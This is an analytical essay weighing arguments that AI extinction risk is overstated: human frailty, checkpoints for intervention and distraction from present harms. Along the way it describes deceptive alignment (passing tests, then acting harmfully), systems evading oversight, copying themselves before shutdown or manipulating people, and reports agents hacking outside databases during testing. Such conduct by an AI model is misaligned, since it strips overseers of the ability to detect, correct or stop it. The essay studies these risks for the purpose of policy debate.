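The authors doubt that people can change their failings enough. They cite researchers who argue that human physical and mental limits will prevent anyone from monitoring or managing AGI adequately. They add that Hinton and LeCun assess the danger so differently that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong, and suggest that more drastic steps may be needed as a result. The disagreement is a good reason to doubt that society will recognise the failings that matter, but it is weaker support for drastic steps because the experts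 recommending them may be the ones who are wrong.

Even a large improvement may not be enough. Suppose twenty organisations build very powerful systems and each has an independent 5% chance per decade of making a catastrophic mistake. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 64%. If all twenty halve their risk, the chance falls to about 40%, which is still intolerable.

A supporter can answer that people don't have to become wiser or kinder. Narayanan and Kapoor list industries in which competition drove companies to neglect safety, including meatpacking, mining and early aviation, and say that such races end once regulation forces companies to bear the costs of poor safety. The owners were presumably as greedy afterwards as before, but institutions compensated for the greed they could not remove. This is a strong answer with historical support, although those industries had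 accidents to learn from, and enough people survived to learn from them.

Hardly anyone disputes that society has reasons other than existential risk to reduce human failings. Swoboda and colleagues mention two fields that already work on this, technology ethics and Value Sensitive Design, which builds ethical considerations into a product from the start. But these other reasons justify only as much effort as the ordinary harm deserves. A city should test its chatbot until it stops giving illegal advice, but that harm doesn't justify testing it to the standard that a threat to the species would require.

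People also fail to act on good reasons. In the autumn of 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor discussed pandemics in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. A 2019 report convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. At least eleven high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, but governments never carried out most of them, apparently because voters reward spending on relief but not on preparation. Society failed to act even though the warnings were clear and the remedy was cheap, which is evidence against any plan that relies on society to correct its failings.

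### Whether takeover scenarios are still needed

Even if people could correct the relevant failings, they would first have to know which ones were relevant, and Swoboda and colleagues suggest that finding out may itself require studying extreme scenarios. A good example is deceptive alignment, the possibility that a system behaves well during testing and harmfully once it has enough power. A careful engineer who had never considered takeover would find a clean test record reassuring, without realising that the system might have its own reasons for passing and that trusting the record could be a fatal mistake.

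The argument has a further problem, because Swoboda and colleagues count failure to ensure value alignment as a frailty in design. If it is one, reducing the relevant frailties includes learning how to give a very capable system the right goals, and researchers worried about takeover spend much of their effort on this. A supporter of the argument would be asking society to correct a failing while withholding money from the people working on it.

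The supporter's best answer is that a little of this work is enough. The conclusion rules out only "significant resources", and a small group could describe the main takeover scenarios well enough for everyone else to know what to guard against. That is reasonable for the scenarios, but detecting deception takes far more resources than describing it. Nor has anyone shown that society lacks the resources to work on ordinary failings and takeover at once, and Swoboda and colleagues say that a critic who thinks so would have to substantiate it.

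### AI as an amplifier

Narayanan and Kapoor's version of the argument avoids much of this trouble because it does not require human frailty to be behind every catastrophe. They expect people and organisations to remain in control of systems far more advanced than today's, and they think the usual conception of superintelligence is incoherent. They are most concerned about AI amplifying existing instabilities in society. People will use AI to advance their own interests, and in doing so may entrench discrimination, concentrate power and weaken the free press. The Industrial Revolution similarly brought harsh working conditions and exploitation, though its machines had no goals of their own.

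Their claim about defences most strengthens the frailty argument. They think the measures society needs against human attackers, such as better cybersecurity and hardened infrastructure, would also protect it against a misaligned system. If nobody can break into a power grid, it matters little whether the intruder is a criminal gang or a program. Work on ordinary threats would then address much of the danger of takeover, even if the takeover began without human fault.

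Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a system could misread its instructions on a catastrophic scale. Organisations try a system on small jobs before they trust it with large ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an important engineering problem, but they think defenders have the advantage because defenders can examine a system's internals and rely on several layers of protection.

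But some defences help against one danger and not the other. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that encouraging competition and releasing models openly would make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They cautiously favour both policies anyway. To weigh that advice, a government needs an estimate of the danger of takeover, or at least a way of thinking about it, which requires the kind of research that supporters of the frailty argument consider largely unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, a large omission when human malice is part of the worry.

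The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) develops the argument in response to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson agrees that AI will change the labour market slowly, but he thinks its dangers differ from those of earlier technologies because models acquire abilities that even their developers did not expect. He thinks this justifies restrictions on what companies can release.

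In reply, Narayanan and Kapoor grant that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, since an attacker need not reorganise a company before doing harm. They rely instead on the balance between attack and defence. In the internet's early years, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Society adapted through better software, quicker repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, without restricting access to computers. Programs that find flaws on a scale no person could match have been freely available for years, and they became tools of defence. In biology, an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and each gives others a chance to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, though they admit that the American government is bad at the ordinary policymaking this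 requires.

A 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal makes a similar argument. Its two authors say they have no expertise in AI, but they have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from apocalyptic ones. Writing after the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents hacked into outside databases during testing, they saw little evidence that the agents had acted of their own volition. In their experience, new risks usually resemble old ones more than people acknowledge. They think the debate about misalignment has taken time and attention from the more obvious danger of human misuse.

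They go further and call misalignment an incoherent concept, because people apply the word both to a model that follows instructions to make a bioweapon and to one that hacks a website without permission. But the first is misuse and only the second is misalignment, and the two are easy to distinguish. Their more serious objection is that there is no single human will for a machine to serve, and that armies want machines that kill. Even so, a system that killed everyone would frustrate almost every human purpose, so people do not have to agree on much to want to prevent it.

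The essay is more persuasive when it argues that extinction is the wrong standard for AI safety. It discusses a 2025 RAND study of various ways AI could cause extinction. The study ruled out nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, but found it plausible that AI could secretly produce enough potent greenhouse gas to do so. The essay asks why a system able to commandeer that much industry could not also make more warheads. Geist had made a related point at the 2024 panel, saying that a country could probably build a nuclear arsenal capable of causing extinction if it really wanted to. In any case, a war that killed hundreds of millions would be worth preventing even if billions survived. This greatly strengthens the independent reason for reducing misuse, but it is no reason to do less about takeover.

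### When slow decay is existential

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks ordinary failings could be a route to existential catastrophe, whereas most people who make the frailty argument treat them as an alternative to existential risk. She distinguishes decisive existential risk, in which something like an uncontrollable superintelligence causes an abrupt catastrophe, from accumulative existential risk, in which many AI-related harms gradually weaken society until a critical event causes an irreversible collapse. She likens the accumulative kind to a frog in slowly heating water. The Debrief quotes her as seeing "no inherent reason" to consider the accumulative hypothesis less likely than the decisive one, though she adds that the accumulative hypothesis needs more support.

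In a hypothetical country, convincing fakes have destroyed trust in the news, a few companies run every essential service, and hackers regularly disrupt those services. The country might get by for decades, then fail to contain a pandemic that it would once have survived. The damage would be existential only if the same thing happened almost everywhere and nobody was able to rebuild.

Narayanan and Kapoor use Kasirzadeh's term but do not accept her conclusion. In their newsletter they cite chatbots, which send far fewer readers to news sites than search engines did and so speed the decline of journalism. Unlike pandemics, which people forget because they are rare, institutional decay is everywhere, so people get used to it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such risks extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. They also say that Kasirzadeh's account relies largely on hostile actors such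 as cyberattackers, whereas they themselves worry about the current path of capitalism.

Irreversibility is the weakest part of the accumulative hypothesis. Societies have often lost institutions and rebuilt them, and Nidhi Kalra, another member of the RAND panel, called humans "an incredibly resilient species". Boudreaux avoids this difficulty by widening the definition of existential risk to include a future in which people survive but no longer do anything meaningful or feel connected to one another. That future would be terrible, but showing that it is likely would not show that extinction or collapse is likely.

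Accumulative risk supports the frailty argument in one respect, because work on ordinary failings would prevent some existential catastrophes directly. But researchers would also have to find out which harms compound and when recovery becomes impossible. The argument's conclusion could still hold, because it is only about superintelligence, AGI and takeover, but nobody could use it to dismiss existential risk in general.

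Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, calls existential risk a legitimate research topic and objects only to treating extinction by superintelligence as the sole or most urgent reason for AI policy. She and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Very few dealt explicitly with extinction, and roughly two thirds proposed or tested practical remedies. If these papers are typical, a funder who accepted the frailty argument would find little extinction research to cut in the academic literature, though the review did not cover work that companies and independent institutes published elsewhere.

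### Whether AI is like earlier technologies

Kasirzadeh wants AI to follow the example of aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals, where engineers built in redundancy, monitored for faults and improved their standards over decades by learning from failures. She accepts that AI poses fundamentally different challenges, but thinks its standards could evolve in the same way. Critics of this approach think two differences between AI and these industries could prevent it from working.

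AI systems increasingly act on their own. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, published in *Science* in 2024 by Bengio, Hinton and others, warned that companies were turning to general-purpose systems that "autonomously act and pursue goals", and that people could irreversibly lose control of them. Unlike a neglected steamboat boiler, a system with a goal to protect might hide its faults from inspectors. Its owners could then correct their original mistake and still be unable to correct the system. This possibility also weakens the argument that organisations will discover faults by starting with small jobs, because a trial is informative only if the system will behave the same way when more is at stake.

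*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of a non sequitur. It accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. This objection is sound, because the speed at which a technology's effects arrive does not show what kind of technology it is. But it is stronger against Narayanan and Kapoor's economics than against their account of misuse, because their reply to Thompson explicitly does not rely on slow adoption. The author calls their view of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong" but still thinks their policy conclusions may be correct.

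The other difference is that there may be no opportunity to learn from failure. If superintelligent AI does pose an existential risk, Swoboda and colleagues say, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly. Martyn Thomas, an emeritus professor at Gresham College, made a similar distinction in comments to the Science Media Centre. He thought existing AI might already produce disinformation good enough to tip a conflict into nuclear war, but that people could counter such risks as they developed. Threats from future AI, he said, "might materialise much more suddenly". Regulators made steamboats safer after some had exploded, and programmers improved their defences after worms had spread, but people could not learn in this way if the first serious failure of a new technology killed everyone.

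Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that smaller failures will come first and serve as warnings. That is likely if the system is clumsy, because it will fail at easy tasks as well as hard ones, but less likely if it is capable enough to wait, because it would have no reason to attempt a takeover before it expected to succeed. The frailty argument therefore depends on whether anyone could build such a capable system, and Swoboda and colleagues take no position on that in their version of it. Narayanan and Kapoor do, since they reject the usual idea of superintelligence and call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. Their view supplies the missing premise, but the case for neglecting takeover then rests mainly on its being improbable and very little on human frailty.

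Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of "speculative" also makes it harder to defend neglecting misalignment. They call a risk speculative if it might really be zero and further observation or research could settle whether it is. Early in 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Nuclear war is different, because no measurement now will reveal what future leaders will do. Narayanan and Kapoor would direct new research funding towards questions that matter if AI is a normal technology. But if catastrophic misalignment resembles the asteroid, people would find out whether the danger is real by researching misalignment, and the frailty argument gives no reason to forgo that research.

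## The checkpoints-for-intervention argument

Supporters of the checkpoints argument expect better of people than supporters of the frailty argument do. They think a hostile superintelligence would need a lot of human help to kill everyone, and that people would have several chances to refuse.

In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker imagined a "Doomsday Computer" that was malevolent, all-powerful, always on and impossible to tamper with. His solution was to not build one. He thought this advice would be easy to follow because, without human cooperation, a power-hungry system would be "an impotent brain in a vat". It would need faster processors, a power supply and robots to act on the world, and people would have to work to provide them.

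Pinker also thinks people would test a system before trusting it. He calls the story of a machine that causes disaster by pursuing a badly chosen goal self-refuting, because it assumes designers gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. As evidence that societies learn caution, he notes that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the early twentieth century. This is good evidence, but governments and engineers needed many accidents to learn from, as they did with steamboats.

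In their *Noema* essay, Richards and colleagues consider three ways one species has driven another to extinction: competing for resources, hunting, and changing the environment. AI does not compete with people for resources, they say, because people supply its electricity, chips and networks. It could manage without them only if machines did all the mining, shipping and chip-making, built the power stations and data centres, and laid the cables. Richards and colleagues expect that to take a long time, since robots improve much more slowly than software. AI could not hunt people unless it controlled weapons of mass destruction, and its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people choose to build.

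They add that a superintelligence would understand its dependence on humanity and try to preserve it, much as people need the plants that produce their oxygen. The comparison only partly supports this, because people depend on plants and still clear forests. A system that depended on human workers would have a reason to keep enough of them alive for as long as it needed them, so dependence might only delay a takeover.

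Richards and colleagues also consider the objection that a superintelligence could manipulate people into building its power stations or firing weapons for it. Their answer is to teach people to recognise manipulation and write software to catch it, as companies already do against phishing. They think trying to predict a superintelligence's tactics yields no concrete measures. This is sensible advice about fraud, but in giving it they accept that the physical barriers are only as strong as the judgement of the people guarding them.

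In the *Noema* essay, checkpoints serve as warnings as well as barriers. Richards and colleagues believe that "we will know in advance" when the danger is becoming credible, and can make it a priority then. This works only if the warning leaves enough time for the remedy. If automating the economy took ten years from the first obvious signs, and learning to control the systems running it took twenty, waiting for the signs would leave people ten years short.

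Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman at Google, made the simplest form of the argument at a conference in Stockholm in 2016. Gizmodo's *This is What Eric Schmidt Thinks About AI Fears* quotes him asking, "don't you think the humans would notice this, and start turning off the computers?" He then imagined people racing to switch off computers while the AI moved itself to others, but dismissed this as the plot of a movie. Some of Google's own researchers took the problem more seriously. HotHardware's *Google's Schmidt Claims Fears Of Killer Skynet AI Wiping Out Humans* noted that a team at DeepMind, which Google owned, was working with Oxford scientists on a way for an operator to "press the big red button".

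By May 2023 Schmidt was calling AI an existential risk, which he defined as "many, many, many, many people harmed or killed", a looser standard than extinction. According to Business Insider, he worried about systems that could find unknown flaws in software or discover new kinds of biology, and wanted governments to keep the technology away from "evil people". Swoboda and colleagues point out that he had changed his mind about AI's dangers but had not retracted his earlier argument, since his new concern was misuse.

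He came closer to a retraction in December 2024. Fortune (2024) reported his view that once a system can improve itself, people should seriously think about unplugging it and must make sure it cannot stop them. When his interviewer asked whether such a powerful system could resist, he replied, according to Quartz, that "in theory, we better have somebody with a hand on the plug". He was now describing the ability to switch the machines off as something people would have to arrange, whereas in 2016 he had assumed that they would notice the danger and do it.

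### The argument in premises

Swoboda and colleagues combine these statements into an argument with three premises. Slightly simplified, it runs:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after development had passed several distinct checkpoints.
2. The checkpoints include:
   - building the system, or not building it;
   - giving up control of the resources it needs to exist and function;
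   - developing a fully automated economy;
   - giving the system access to weapons of mass destruction or the means of biological warfare;
   - shutting it down if it begins to pose a threat.
3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene and so prevent or reduce the danger.

Conclusion: people are able to prevent existential threats from superintelligent AI by making the right decisions at these points.

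Strictly, the conclusion does not follow. Under premise 3, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger, but the conclusion is that they are able to prevent it. A guest in a house with a piano has an opportunity to play but may not know how. A supporter can make the argument valid by replacing premise 3 with the claim that people who try to stop the danger at any checkpoint will succeed, but that claim is much harder to defend.

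Even after the repair, the conclusion is only about what people can do, and most of those who issue the warning agree with it. Swoboda and colleagues quote Bengio, Hinton and others as saying there is a responsible path "if we have the wisdom to take it". Campaigners who want to prohibit superintelligence give the same advice as Pinker. Concluding that extinction is unlikely, or that addressing the risk can wait, requires the further premise that people will probably use at least one checkpoint in time. Repeated opportunities don't guarantee that they will, just as many smokers never quit despite having the chance every day for forty years.

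Of the five checkpoints Swoboda and colleagues discuss, only the decision to build comes before superintelligence arrives, and they have little faith in the other four. They think a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, hack into weapons facilities that nobody had given it access to, and copy itself before anyone tried to switch it off. This reply to the checkpoints argument is strong if the system is a superintelligence, but weaker if it is only very capable.

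Their division into before and after is also less fixed than it looks. Governments and companies are deciding what to automate and which weapons to keep out of AI's control while they can still outwit the systems in question. A superintelligence could not have influenced government decisions made before it existed, though it might later find a way around them.

### From having an opportunity to using it

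For a checkpoint to save anyone, people have to recognise it, be able to act, want to act, and act together.

Checkpoints are difficult to recognise even for the people building the systems. Swoboda and colleagues note that the most advanced models have shown abilities that were hard to predict, and that tools for examining a model's inner workings can produce plausible but wrong explanations. Breakthroughs can also come suddenly. The automation of the economy might be even harder to recognise as a checkpoint, because the operators of each port, warehouse and chip factory would automate for their own reasons, and nobody would ever have to choose whether humanity should become dispensable.

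People who recognise the danger may still lack the power to act. A government might be alarmed by a data centre in another country, where it has no authority. An engineer might have the authority to shut a system down but no working way to do it. Sometimes people can intervene, but the consequences deter them. If power grids, banks and communications all relied on a system, Swoboda and colleagues say, switching it off could disrupt much of society, and an official who was only 60% sure of the threat might well hesitate.

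Schmidt's example shows that someone can see a checkpoint and not want to use it. In April 2023, weeks before he called AI an existential risk, he opposed the proposed six-month pause because "it will simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023). His position could have been rational, since a country that stops when its rival doesn't may lose its lead without making anybody safer. Companies also stand to profit from continuing, which gives them a reason to play down the risk.

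That is why people often have to act together. A developer who stops alone bears all the losses from stopping, while the danger continues elsewhere. Swoboda and colleagues observe that no leading laboratory joined the 2023 pause.

A checkpoint fails if any of these four conditions fails. If each has an 84% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all four hold is 0.84 to the fourth power, or about 50%. Someone could therefore be fairly optimistic about people's awareness, power, motives and cooperation, and still think there is about a 50% chance that they will miss a given checkpoint.

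### How much safety five checkpoints add

The intuition behind the checkpoints argument is that humanity needs to intervene at only one checkpoint, provided that the intervention works. If people miss each of five checkpoints with probability 1/2, and the misses are independent, the chance that they miss all five is 1/32, or about 3%.

Independence does most of the work in that calculation. Suppose instead that there is a 30% chance of some common cause, such as an arms race, that raises the chance of missing each checkpoint to 0.9. Otherwise the chance of missing each one is about 0.33. People still miss any given checkpoint half the time overall, because 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.33 is about 0.5. But the chance that they miss all five is now:

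0.3 × 0.9⁵ + 0.7 × 0.33⁵ ≈ 0.18

The danger has risen from 3% to 18%, although no single checkpoint has become less reliable on average. Almost all of the 18% comes from the case where the common cause is present.

Adding checkpoints helps much less in such a world. With ten independent checkpoints, the chance of missing all of them falls to about 0.1%, but with the common cause it falls only to about 10%. Critics of the warning who list more opportunities to intervene therefore show little unless they also explain why people who missed the earlier ones would take the later ones.

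An arms race is only one possible common cause. A system that deceived its testers could get through several checkpoints by the same deception, and very rapid progress would leave less time to act at all of them. Dependence between checkpoints can also make people safer. A narrow escape at one might frighten them into intervening at the next, so the chance of missing all five could be lower than 3%. All these probabilities are invented, and they show only that a supporter of the argument must address how the checkpoints are connected.

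Pinker's advice, "don't build one", by contrast, works only if every capable developer refrains. If ten developers each independently have a 90% chance of refraining, the chance that all ten refrain is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. To raise that chance to 90%, each developer would have to be about 99% likely to refrain.

A common cause could improve those odds. If one treaty governed all ten developers, with a 90% chance that they all obeyed it and a 10% chance that they all ignored it, the chance that all ten would refrain would be 90% instead of 35%. Closely linked decisions would therefore help a strategy of "don't build one", whereas a series of later checkpoints works better if one failure does not lead to the next.

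### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity might survive AI. In a technical plateau, building an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity proves too difficult. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans research into such AI. Under alignment, extremely powerful systems exist but have no goal that would lead them to destroy humanity. Under oversight, some systems do have such a goal, but people reliably detect and disable them.

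The checkpoints argument draws on only two of these. Deciding not to build a dangerous system is a cultural plateau, and noticing one and switching it off is oversight. A technical plateau or successful alignment would save humanity even if nobody intervened at the last moment.

Pinker relies on those possibilities too. He doubts that general intelligence is a coherent idea. He also thinks that grasping what people mean by a request is part of intelligence, so a machine clever enough to be dangerous would not misread its instructions as badly as the genie in a fable. Refuting the checkpoints argument would therefore leave much of his case intact. But his claim about instructions is in tension with his claim that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", because a machine could understand exactly what its owner meant and not want to do it.

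Each way of surviving faces obstacles. Cappelen and colleagues cite the pace of recent progress and the prospect of AI improving AI as reasons to doubt a technical plateau. They add that the threat may not require superintelligence, because millions of systems no cleverer than people could be dangerous if they controlled weapons and large parts of the economy. Some sceptics argue that language models will never learn to plan, however large they grow. Cappelen and colleagues reply that this matters more for the next few decades than for the few thousand years they are considering.

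A ban would require decision-makers to believe that AI is extremely dangerous, to judge that the danger outweighs the benefits, and to coordinate. Few people believed AI was extremely dangerous when the paper appeared. Cappelen and colleagues quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who said in April 2024 that there was no emergency yet, only "a line on a graph that weirdos like me believe in". They also doubt that a ban could clearly separate systems safe enough to keep from those too dangerous to build. Banning all machine learning would be clearer but would mean sacrificing far more. AI will also become harder to give up as people rely on it more.

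They suggest three ways a ban might still come about. People might reflect and change their minds, as they did about slavery. AI systems might persuade people to stop. Or an accident might frighten people into a ban, as the *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships. To have that effect, an accident would have to be large, obviously the fault of AI, and hard to blame on a detail engineers could easily fix. Small accidents are likely but probably wouldn't lead to a ban, and the larger ones that might are less likely to happen. Even great harm may not be enough, since cars kill more than a million people a year and governments have not banned them.

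Cappelen and colleagues therefore imagine that in 2030 a safety measure stops an AI system that could have destroyed a small city. Because the city survives, nobody restrains further research, and in 2040 a stronger system evades the same safety measure and destroys humanity. Success at the first checkpoint has made people more likely to miss the next. Cappelen and colleagues recommend "accident leveraging", which means using any accident or near miss to argue for restrictions. They do not say that people should let accidents happen, since an accident does harm of its own and may not lead to a ban. Near misses seem more promising than accidents, because engineers can prevent a disaster and still tell the public how close it came.

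Commercial pressure works against alignment, because companies want AI workers that advance their employer's interests, often at other people's expense. Powerful systems may also compete with humanity for scarce resources or resist human attempts to control them. A harmless system with no interest in human affairs would not end the danger. Cappelen and colleagues say that if such a system left for outer space, developers would go back to work on something more useful.

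Every oversight safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor, a shutdown switch or a lie detector for AI. Small risks add up over time. If oversight has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing catastrophically each year, the chance of avoiding such a failure for a thousand years is only about 37%. Better AI might produce better safeguards, but Cappelen and colleagues expect danger to outpace safety at times. They also expect developers to use up any margin of safety by making their systems more powerful.

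That argument fails if the yearly risk shrinks fast enough. If the risk were 1% in the first decade and halved every decade after that, the total would never exceed 2%. Cappelen and colleagues give reasons to expect risk to grow with capability, but they do not rule out that safeguards could keep reducing it.

### Estimating the danger

Cappelen and colleagues compare the four ways of surviving to slices of Swiss cheese, with disaster happening only if it passes through a hole in every slice. They estimate the probability of disaster by multiplying together the four chances that each way of surviving fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. They illustrate the method with imaginary people of different outlooks. In the table, each percentage before the last column is the chance that a way of surviving saves humanity if all those to its left have failed.

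| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist's and the pessimist's estimates of the chance of destruction differ by a factor of 6,561. The preprint mistakenly applies that factor to the chance of survival, where their estimates differ by a factor of only about three. It also describes a hesitant pessimist who gives each way of surviving a 5% to 25% chance, and reports the resulting chance of destruction as 24% to 81%, when the correct range is about 32% to 81%.

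Neither slip affects the paper's main conclusion, which is that the chance of destruction is significant, say at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance can only get the risk down to 5% by being 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work. This is a useful test for sceptics, who have to justify that confidence. But the multiplication doesn't show that the strong optimist is wrong. Cappelen and colleagues reject strong optimism because of the obstacles they describe, and a reader who finds those obstacles unconvincing can remain a strong optimist.

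The 5% figure covers a few thousand years and includes a drastic, lasting fall in population and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, so it is not a forecast of extinction this century. The figure also depends on the list of ways to survive being complete. A fifth way with an even chance of success would halve every figure in the last column.

People using this method are also likely to err in the other direction and underestimate the danger. They have to estimate how well alignment would go in a world where a ban has already failed. If the ban failed because countries were racing one another, those countries would probably rush their work on alignment and oversight too. People who fill in the table from their general impression of each possibility will overlook this, which is the same mistake as treating the checkpoints as independent.

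### Frail people at the checkpoints

The frailty argument weakens the checkpoints argument, because the frailer people are, the less anyone can trust them to intervene at a checkpoint. Ignorance and bias make danger harder to recognise, and slow reactions limit what people can do about a fast machine. Selfishness weakens the wish to stop, and poor coordination prevents people from stopping together. The same governments and companies would be in charge at most of the checkpoints, so the same failings could plausibly cause them to miss every one.

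Pinker would say that people brilliant enough to build such a machine would not be so careless with it. But the people who build a system often don't decide when to release it, and intelligent people make mistakes, as the engineers behind Epic's sepsis tool did. Richards and colleagues face a similar difficulty, because their distraction argument depends on governments having limited attention, yet they rely on those governments to notice when the danger becomes real.

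A critic can consistently make both the human frailty and checkpoints arguments, because ordinary failings might cause many limited harms, while extinction would require a long run of failures by people with every reason to fear for their own lives. A critic could also propose reducing those failings so that the checkpoints work better. That is reasonable, but it means doing more work to prevent catastrophe, including work on how to recognise a dangerous system, so it does not justify complacency.

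The tension is also a problem for the other side. Swoboda and colleagues think human failings may make more drastic steps necessary, and a worldwide ban on superintelligence would be one of them. But a ban would require more of people than any other checkpoint, because every developer would have to comply for as long as the danger lasts. Anyone who expects human frailty to undermine the other checkpoints has to explain why a ban would hold.

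One answer is to make the ban depend on fewer people. Cappelen and colleagues point out that the chips used to train large models are scarce and extremely difficult to make, and that proposals exist for monitoring or restricting their use. A ban enforced by controlling these chips would rely on a few manufacturers and the governments that supervise them, and much less on every developer's self-restraint.

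## Does concern about extinction take attention, money or law from present harms?

The distraction argument depends on a factual claim that few of its supporters tried to test. When critics complained in 2023 that extinction had hijacked the debate, they had no measurements of whether people who hear about extinction care less about biased decisions or fraud, or whether legislators and funders who take up one concern drop the other. Researchers have since run experiments on public concern. The evidence on press coverage, law and money is mostly records of what happened, which are hard to interpret because attention to present harms can rise and still be lower than it would have been without the talk of extinction.

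### Public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines so that they all had the style of *The New York Times*. They registered 69 hypotheses in advance, including the distraction hypothesis.

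Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February 2024, 3,000 Americans rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up likelihood with severity, so in May they asked another 3,000 people, half of them British, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In June they asked 4,800 Americans all three questions.

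The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines, compared with reading none. The figure in brackets is the P value, adjusted for the number of hypotheses. Without an adjustment, 69 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four false positives even if the headlines had no effect.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (<0.01) | not asked | +0.25 (0.01) |
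| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (<0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Reading the existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of existential harm. It did not consistently lower any rating of immediate harm, and in Study 1 it raised one. Whatever they had read, participants in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They expected both kinds of harm to have about the same impact, which is strange if existential harm includes extinction. People may discount the impact of things they don't believe will happen.

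In Study 2, people who read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The distraction argument predicts such a fall, and the result only just missed significance after adjustment. Study 3 did not replicate it. The P value in Study 3 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so its estimate is compatible with a fall of up to about 0.2 points but not with one of 0.4.

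But the two estimates differ by more than would usually happen by chance. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate harm, whereas everyone in Study 3 was American and rated all the statements. The headlines may have had a real effect on some people or on some harms. It is safer to conclude that a few headlines have no large, general effect on concern than to accept the claim in the paper's title that existential risk narratives "do not distract".

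The rating scales also make displacement hard to see, because a participant can give both kinds of risk an eight. Rankings would force a choice, and Hoes and Gilardi did ask for them, as well as for views on AI policies and the importance of other societal issues, but the main article reports only the capability, likelihood and impact ratings. Reading five headlines once in a survey also doesn't closely reproduce the effect of months of news. The experiments are good evidence about what people worry about, but they don't test what a parliament debates or what a foundation funds.

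*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) tested a stronger exposure than five headlines. It surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard book talk of about an hour, in which Soares argued that advanced AI threatens extinction and Kestin, a Harvard physicist, put counterarguments to him. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or comparable disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. These people chose to attend, and Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk. More relevant here, the survey had no questions about present harms, though some could easily be added to the next survey of this kind.

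Most polls taken over longer periods show worry about extinction and worry about present harms rising together. YouGov found that, compared with March 2025, more Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race and slightly more were very concerned about particular effects of AI, but fewer expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry. In a Gallup survey (2026), 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. The rise was sharpest among adults under 30, from 62% to 75%.

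This doesn't prove that one worry feeds the other, since better and more widely used AI could raise both. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also reports a conflicting result from a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries. Concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, while campaigners were talking about extinction more. If that is right, the distraction argument fails at an earlier step than its critics suppose, because the warnings weren't holding the public's attention. But the figure is second-hand and the YouGov polls covered only the United States, so the result supports only a tentative conclusion.

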